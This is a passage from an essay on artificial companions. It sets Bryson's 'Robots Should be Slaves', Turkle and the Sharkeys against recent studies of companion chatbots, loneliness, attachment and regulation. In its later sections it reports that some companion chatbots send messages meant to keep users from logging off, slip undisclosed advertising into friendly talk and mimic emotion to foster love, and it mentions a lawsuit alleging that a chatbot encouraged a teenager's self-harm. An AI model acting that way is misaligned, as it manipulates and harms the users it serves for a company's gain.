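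Later philosophers have returned to the same difficulty. Sven Nyholm, in an account by the Rackham Graduate School, accepts that a robot could be programmed to follow a person around, but says this would leave out the idea that commitment is a kind of choice. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) cites the philosopher Alain Badiou, for whom the risk of failure is part of what gives love its meaning, and concludes that a companion optimised for its user's preferences removes that risk. Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021), in *The Technological Future of Love*, weigh both sides. Manufacturing a lover to order would give people more control over whom they love, which fits the value they place on autonomy, but it might also remove the need for vulnerability and compromise. They add that people usually think of someone they love as irreplaceable.

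### Bryson's servants

Bryson wanted robots that anyone could replace. She counted a talking digital assistant as a robot, because it perceives and acts in the world, so her chapter applies to Wilks's Companions as well as to machines with legs or wheels. She made four claims:

1. It is good and useful to have servants, provided that nobody is dehumanised.
2. A servant need not be a person, so a robot can do the job.
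3. People are right to own robots, and it is natural that they do.
4. Nobody should encourage owners to believe that a robot is a person, or leave them believing it.

Bryson meant by her title that robots should be "servants you own", not "people you own". People design, build and sell robots and decide their goals, so in her view people undoubtedly own them. A robot cannot mind being a servant unless somebody programs it to mind. She thought people resist this conclusion partly because they would like the power to create life, and partly because they are unsure what makes someone human and so count anything that senses, remembers and speaks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had recommended being generous when in doubt, since it would be terrible to mistreat a being with feelings, but Bryson answered that generosity does harm too.

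For an individual, Bryson judged over-identification by how much time and money the owner gives the machine, what the owner gives up for it, and whether the exchange is worthwhile for everyone affected. She suspected that radio, television and computer games were already using up people's limited attention for social relationships. She offered this as an explanation for the decline in community life that the political scientist Robert Putnam had documented in the United States, but did not test it. A robot would be even more tempting because it is undemanding. Its owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory, or switch it off to go to bed early.

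Bryson conceded that isolated old people are healthier with a dog and that a robot might help them in a similar way, so over-identifying with one could sometimes do more good than harm. The elderly owner on Wilks's sofa may be one of these exceptions. She compared the problem to setting welfare benefits, where no level of support helps everybody who needs it without tempting somebody who does not.

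The danger with institutions is that they blame the machine. Some government-funded researchers were suggesting that battlefield robots might make more ethical decisions than soldiers. Bryson replied that responsibility belongs to those who build and command the weapon, and that a gun is no more a moral agent than a dishwasher. Her civilian example was an unstaffed railway station where the six o'clock train fails to stop on a Sunday morning. The ticket machine may offer more languages than a rural clerk, but nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi to the airport. By automating the job, the company has also lowered the standard of service passengers can expect.

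Bryson concluded that builders have a duty to make robots that their owners have no obligations to. They should mass-produce the bodies and continuously back up the memories off-site, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire. The robot should not suffer, and if possible it should not look human. Owners should have access to the program itself as well as the friendly interface, because this would help them think about the robot accurately. She did not object to people naming or petting their robots, provided that most people understood what a robot was and spent time and money on it according to its usefulness.

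The Cog study casts doubt on this plan, since the children learned how the robot worked and kept treating it as they had before. Bryson could reply that she cares about how people spend their time and money, not whether they feel something, and the study did not measure spending. Her backups would spare owners the grief of losing a robot, but they may also unintentionally prolong attachments that would otherwise end when the robot broke. The children with broken Furbies did not want another Furby, but they would presumably have welcomed the same one in a new body.

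### Bryson's clarification and Prescott's objection

In a later blog post, Bryson explained that she had stopped using the slave line in talks. She had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, and had thought the word would make it obvious that robots are not human. She now accepted that nobody can use the word without invoking the history of human slavery. In a 2021 update, she added that her choice of metaphor might "now seem insane", though engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for pairs of devices.

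She kept the argument, which is clearer in a 2016 update than in the chapter. She argued that we should not own moral subjects, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. Since economics and politics mean that we will own whatever we manufacture, we should not manufacture moral subjects. She excluded the androids of *Blade Runner*, which she regarded as modified human clones, and said that clones should not be slaves.

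This argument depends on builders knowing which features would turn a machine into a moral subject, and Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, doubts that anyone knows. He criticises a set of principles for robotics in which the EPSRC, a British research council, described robots as "just tools". He cites Bryson's chapter only in a note, but much of his case bears on it. Prescott, who is a director of a company that develops companion robots, distinguishes what a robot is from how people see it, and each combination of the two raises a different problem.

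| | People see only a tool | People see more than a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is only a tool | Designers must not mislead users (the EPSRC's position) | People may value the relationship, or believe that the robot suffers when it does not |
| The robot has significant psychological capacities | People may cause suffering without realising it | People have to live alongside a new kind of being |

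The objection damages Bryson's position less than the EPSRC's. She was mainly recommending what people should build, and someone who worries about accidentally making a robot that suffers has a good reason to follow her recommendation. But it is hard to carry out, because builders who cannot recognise the capacity for suffering cannot be sure their robots lack it.

Prescott's point about perception is harder for her to answer. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as characters with intentions, even though they could see that these were only shapes. Prescott doubts that making a robot's mechanism visible will decide how people behave towards it, and notes that some Japanese owners mourned their AIBO robot dogs. He would rather study the different bonds people form, some like the bond with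 a car or phone and others like the bond with a pet.

### The Sharkeys on care of the old

Bryson assumed an owner who can give a robot orders and turn it off. Noel and Amanda Sharkey wrote about people with ageing brains, who may not be able to do either. They imagined a near future in which robots and smart homes provide almost all of these people's care, so that they could stay at home for longer, and set out the trade-offs between the benefits and the ethical drawbacks.

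Staying at home is the main benefit, since the alternative is often an institution. But a robot that keeps a confused person safe at home must sometimes restrict what that person does. Masthoff reports two of the Sharkeys' examples: a robot that restrains someone who takes a knife out of a drawer, and one that brings an old person back inside after an escape. The word "escape" suggests that the person is being confined at home. A human carer could ask what the knife was for. A robot that cannot tell whether someone is about to peel an apple or is in danger has to allow both or prevent both. The company that sold it will probably prefer to prevent both, and the robot is then no longer a servant in Bryson's sense.

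Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, put the old person's autonomy ahead of a care robot's other purposes. That would count heavily against taking the knife away. But their framework is for frail people who can still make their own decisions, so it helps less with the confused person in the Sharkeys' example.

Another objection is that robot companions deceive people. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines*, criticised the idea that robots are the only answer to an ageing population. According to Prescott, they hold that a robot can never be a genuine social actor, so using one as a companion is always deceptive. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh disagreed. According to Lancaster University's summary, he compared people's relations with robots to children's relations with teddy bears, or adults' with pets and favourite gadgets, where make-believe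 is part of the value. Prescott makes a similar comparison with theatre audiences, who are moved by a play without believing it.

This reply is good for someone who knows that the robot is pretending, but poor for people with dementia, who may not know and are among the most likely to receive a care robot. The builder's purpose also matters, because a child invents the teddy bear's affection, while a company designs and sells the robot's. *Robots, Love, and Sex* (Sullins, 2012) discusses engineers who program machines to mimic and manipulate emotion so that users will feel love.

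The loss of human contact may be the most serious harm, and it could happen without anyone intending it. Turkle found that families and nursing home staff welcomed Paro. The robot was a real kindness to the old person, but many relatives also found it easier to leave someone playing with a robot than staring at a wall. In their magazine article *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2014) asked readers whether they would like to be left exclusively in the care of robots, which might hold their hands but could not empathise.

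Human care can also be terrible. Turkle's former colleague Richard, severely disabled after a car accident, told her that one aide had pulled him by the hair and another had dragged him by his tubes. He said a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the person who had dragged him, because that person "had a story" and he could find out about it. Turkle took this as a warning against judging care only by how well a machine performs the task. Richard was speaking for himself, though, and Jonathan in the nursing home wanted a listener who would not criticise him. Old people who can still say whether they would prefer a person or a robot should probably get to choose. Relatives will decide for those who no longer can, and the robot may relieve those same relatives of visiting.

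## How the book was received and how it compares with today's companion chatbots

Masthoff, who worked on persuasive and adaptive software at the University of Aberdeen, enjoyed the book despite her complaints. She called it an interesting read, something to discuss at lunch and occasionally laugh about, and thought it supplied many of the arguments for a debate on what Companions should be allowed to do. She found some of the machines in it scary. The Junior Companion reminded her of Big Brother, and she wondered how children would feel if their parents knew what they were doing all the time.

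Masthoff's main objection was to the book's scope. If every autonomous program counts as a companion, the word means little more than "intelligent agent", a term computer scientists already had. She would have left out problem-solving assistants, teaching programs and Nirenburg's virtual patient, since she did not think doctors regard patients as companions. She also wanted an overview of what existing companions could do, and found little on how to build one and hardly any studies of people using them. The neglect of language processing is the oddest gap, because the book appeared in a series on that subject and most of its chapters imagine a machine that talks. Masthoff found the topic only in Nirenburg's chapter and a few remarks by Sloman. A two-page review by Yaghoubzadeh (2012) followed in the German journal *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

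Bryson's chapter, "Robots Should be Slaves", has been cited far more than the rest. The publisher lists 283 works that cite it, compared with 56 for Turkle's chapter, 13 for the Sharkeys', eight for Evans's, three for Pulman's *Conditions for Companionhood*, and one each for Boden's *Conversationalists and confidants* and Lowe's *Identifying your accompanist* (2010). Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a philosophy blog and podcast, introduced Bryson as probably best known for this chapter among her work on the politics and law of robotics. Many of the works that cite her appear from their titles to be about the rights and moral status of machines, or about who is responsible for what machines do. Her warning about how owners spend their time and money seems to have attracted less attention.

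### Wilks's five features in 2026

In his 2018 lecture, Wilks called Siri and Alexa the first commercial attempts to bring talking Companions into people's lives. Neither passed his test of memory and knowledge of the owner, but he believed most of the basic technology already existed and expected much more sophisticated machines soon.

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants, such as ChatGPT, can both now be compared with Wilks's definition. People use both kinds of product for companionship and for practical tasks. In *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and confided in ChatGPT. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues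 surveyed 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of that group, 68% had used a general assistant and only 5% a product designed for companionship. Neither study tested Wilks's definition or compared these products with it.

Most of the COMPANIONS prototypes failed to achieve the first feature, a conversation with no central task, but it is now the easiest feature to find. ChatGPT as a whole has no central task, although many individual conversations with it do have a task. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance, information and writing each accounted for about a quarter of use, and relationships or personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages.

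Wilks's ideal for the second feature was a conversation that lasted a lifetime. No chatbot of this kind is old enough to have managed that, but some people do keep using them for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Of those, 331 still used chatbots, though people who had stopped may have been less likely to reply.

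A company can also end the relationship, even if the companion, like Evans's RELIABOT, cannot choose to leave. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, mentions a group of Chinese women who were distressed when a "boyfriend app" closed in 2023.

The third feature, personal knowledge of the owner, depends on memory. Kirk and colleagues tested how much memory matters by giving some participants a model that could use their earlier chats and others a model that could not. Over four weeks, memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Memory could still matter over longer periods, as Wilks expected, since a month of short conversations gives a program little to remember. This feature also assumes that the user owns the companion, which is more doubtful with Replika, because its users subscribe to a service that the company can change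 or withdraw.

Emotion, the fourth feature, is increasing. Kirk and colleagues had one AI model score the replies of 100 other models, released between 2023 and 2025, for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which includes humour, simulated feelings, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose by about one point a year.

Their main experiment is also a fair test of the Victorian Companion's restraint. The researchers found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People liked moderate warmth best, and the warmest version put them off. In the first session, the warm versions scored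 11 points higher than the cold ones on a 100-point scale of engagingness. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. Wilks was right that a machine can show people too much emotion, but the warm versions still scored slightly higher at the end.

The fifth feature, use of the internet, hardly distinguishes one product from another any more. The "shared initiative" that Wilks demanded in 2010 distinguishes them better. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, Julian De Freitas, who studies the marketing of AI companions, notes that they can check in on an old person unprompted, give reminders about medicine and meals, and suggest something easy to do on a listless day. This is close to what Wilks's Senior Companion, a furry device, was meant to do.

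### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Wilks expected a Companion to be good for lonely people, while Bryson and Turkle worried that it would replace human company. Researchers can now test both ideas by studying people who use companion chatbots, which the book's contributors could not do.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

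People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. Someone having a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The random assignments give better evidence of cause, and their effects were small. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent, which doesn't fit the view that intimate conversation makes people dependent. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, whereas Wilks's handbag was meant to chat for much of the day.

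Kirk and colleagues found clearer signs of attachment. When their conversations ended, people using the warm versions felt sadder than people using the cold ones, by about six points out of 100. Sadness rose over the month with every version, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on. The warm versions became less appealing with time, yet they left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also see in dependence on drugs or gambling, though the effects here were much milder. They also ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation, and found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use.

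Zhao and colleagues instead tested the effect of taking AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which is a small effect. That group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness remained among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Their general emotional state had not improved. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

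About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the chats the researchers collected. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help.

This suggests a drawback of Wilks's proposal that has little to do with attachment. He wanted the handbag to deal with the council's letters and the electricity bill. But an old person who no longer needs a neighbour's help with a letter may see less of the neighbour. Bryson's unstaffed railway station is more relevant to this problem than most of the book's discussion of love.

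Other studies are more favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger, and better than YouTube or journaling. In another study, daily texting with a human peer worked better than texting with a chatbot, but the human pairs had first met briefly in person. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial in which Flourish, a wellness app, modestly increased positive feelings. But an app with a definite therapeutic purpose is not a Companion in Wilks's sense, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, rates the evidence for structured therapeutic chatbots as stronger than that for companions.

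Studies of committed users are less encouraging. In the Character.AI survey, sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. These users chose to use a chatbot, and fewer than 40% answered the second survey, so the result cannot by itself show that companionship lowered their well-being. However, the experiment by Zhao and colleagues also pointed to the importance of human contact.

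The evidence is weakest for older people, Wilks's favourite example of a companion's owners. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials on loneliness, with 190 participants in total. The pooled result favoured the agents but was so uncertain that it is compatible with anything from a very large benefit to considerable harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of a smart speaker were less lonely two months later. This could be because people who feel better talk to their speakers more. De Freitas wants trials of the products that companies sell to older adults, and surveys of the people who use them. Newell made much the same request in the 2010 book.

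### Whether companies exploit attachment

Bryson wanted builders to make robots that an owner could switch off without hesitation. A company that earns money from subscriptions or long conversations has a reason to build ones that users are reluctant to switch off. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, research by De Freitas has shown that some companions send messages designed to keep users from logging off. Sending such messages is also a form of shared initiative, but it serves the company's interests, while under Wilks's third feature a Companion must serve its owner's.

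Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, calls the business "affection as a service". He cites a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. He is most concerned about companions that slip advertising into apparently friendly conversations, even when the user is paying. A user who asks a companion what to do on a lonely evening may not realise that the suggestion is an advertisement. Figueroa would prohibit such undisclosed promotion. He concedes that the loss to any one person may look trivial, but argues that it becomes serious across millions of conversations.

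A company could also build a clinging companion without meaning to. Developers often train models on people's ratings of short conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that such ratings overestimate how engaging people will find a warm model after a month. Training on first impressions would therefore favour more warmth than users want in the long run, and that warmth also increases their attachment.

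No court has fully heard the most serious allegations. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself. Figueroa notes that the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits.

### Confidences and the law

In 2018 Wilks listed six questions about Companions and said he would take them in turn. One was how to control the state's or a company's access to what a Companion knows. He then discusses emotion, appearance, personality and knowledge, but never returns to that question in the text.

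It has become more pressing, because people confide in these programs readily. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with the model. The average rating was 68 out of 100, much higher than for any other sign of attachment, and it was high even for the cold versions. People assigned to emotional topics were more comfortable than people assigned to politics, by about four points in the first week and nine by the fourth.

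Boden worried that a Companion would tell Tommy something he should not hear. When a chatbot runs on a company's servers, the company could learn the secret first. Figueroa draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that each social setting has its own norms about where information may go. Under this theory, a user who tells a companion about an illness has not agreed to let an advertiser use that information. Boden's argument about secrets rests on a similar idea.

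California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which overlaps with Wilks's second and fourth features. It exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, a distinction close to the one Wilks made in 2018. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

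These rules cover what a chatbot tells its user, but they do not settle who may read the user's messages. Figueroa warns that legislation aimed at companion chatbots can overlook advertising. The public supports going further, at least in Britain. McStay and Bakir (2025), in *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance*, surveyed 2,073 adults and found that most favoured regulation. Respondents saw some benefits, such as relief from loneliness, but worried about emotional dependency, deception and risks to children.

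Telling users that a chatbot is artificial can keep them from being deceived, but they may still become attached to it. The users whom Manoli and colleagues studied formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. They resemble the children in the Cog study. Disclosure partly answers the Sparrows' objection that robot companions deceive people, but it is least helpful to the people the Sharkeys wrote about. Someone with dementia may soon forget the notice, and SB 243 requires reminders every three hours only for minors.
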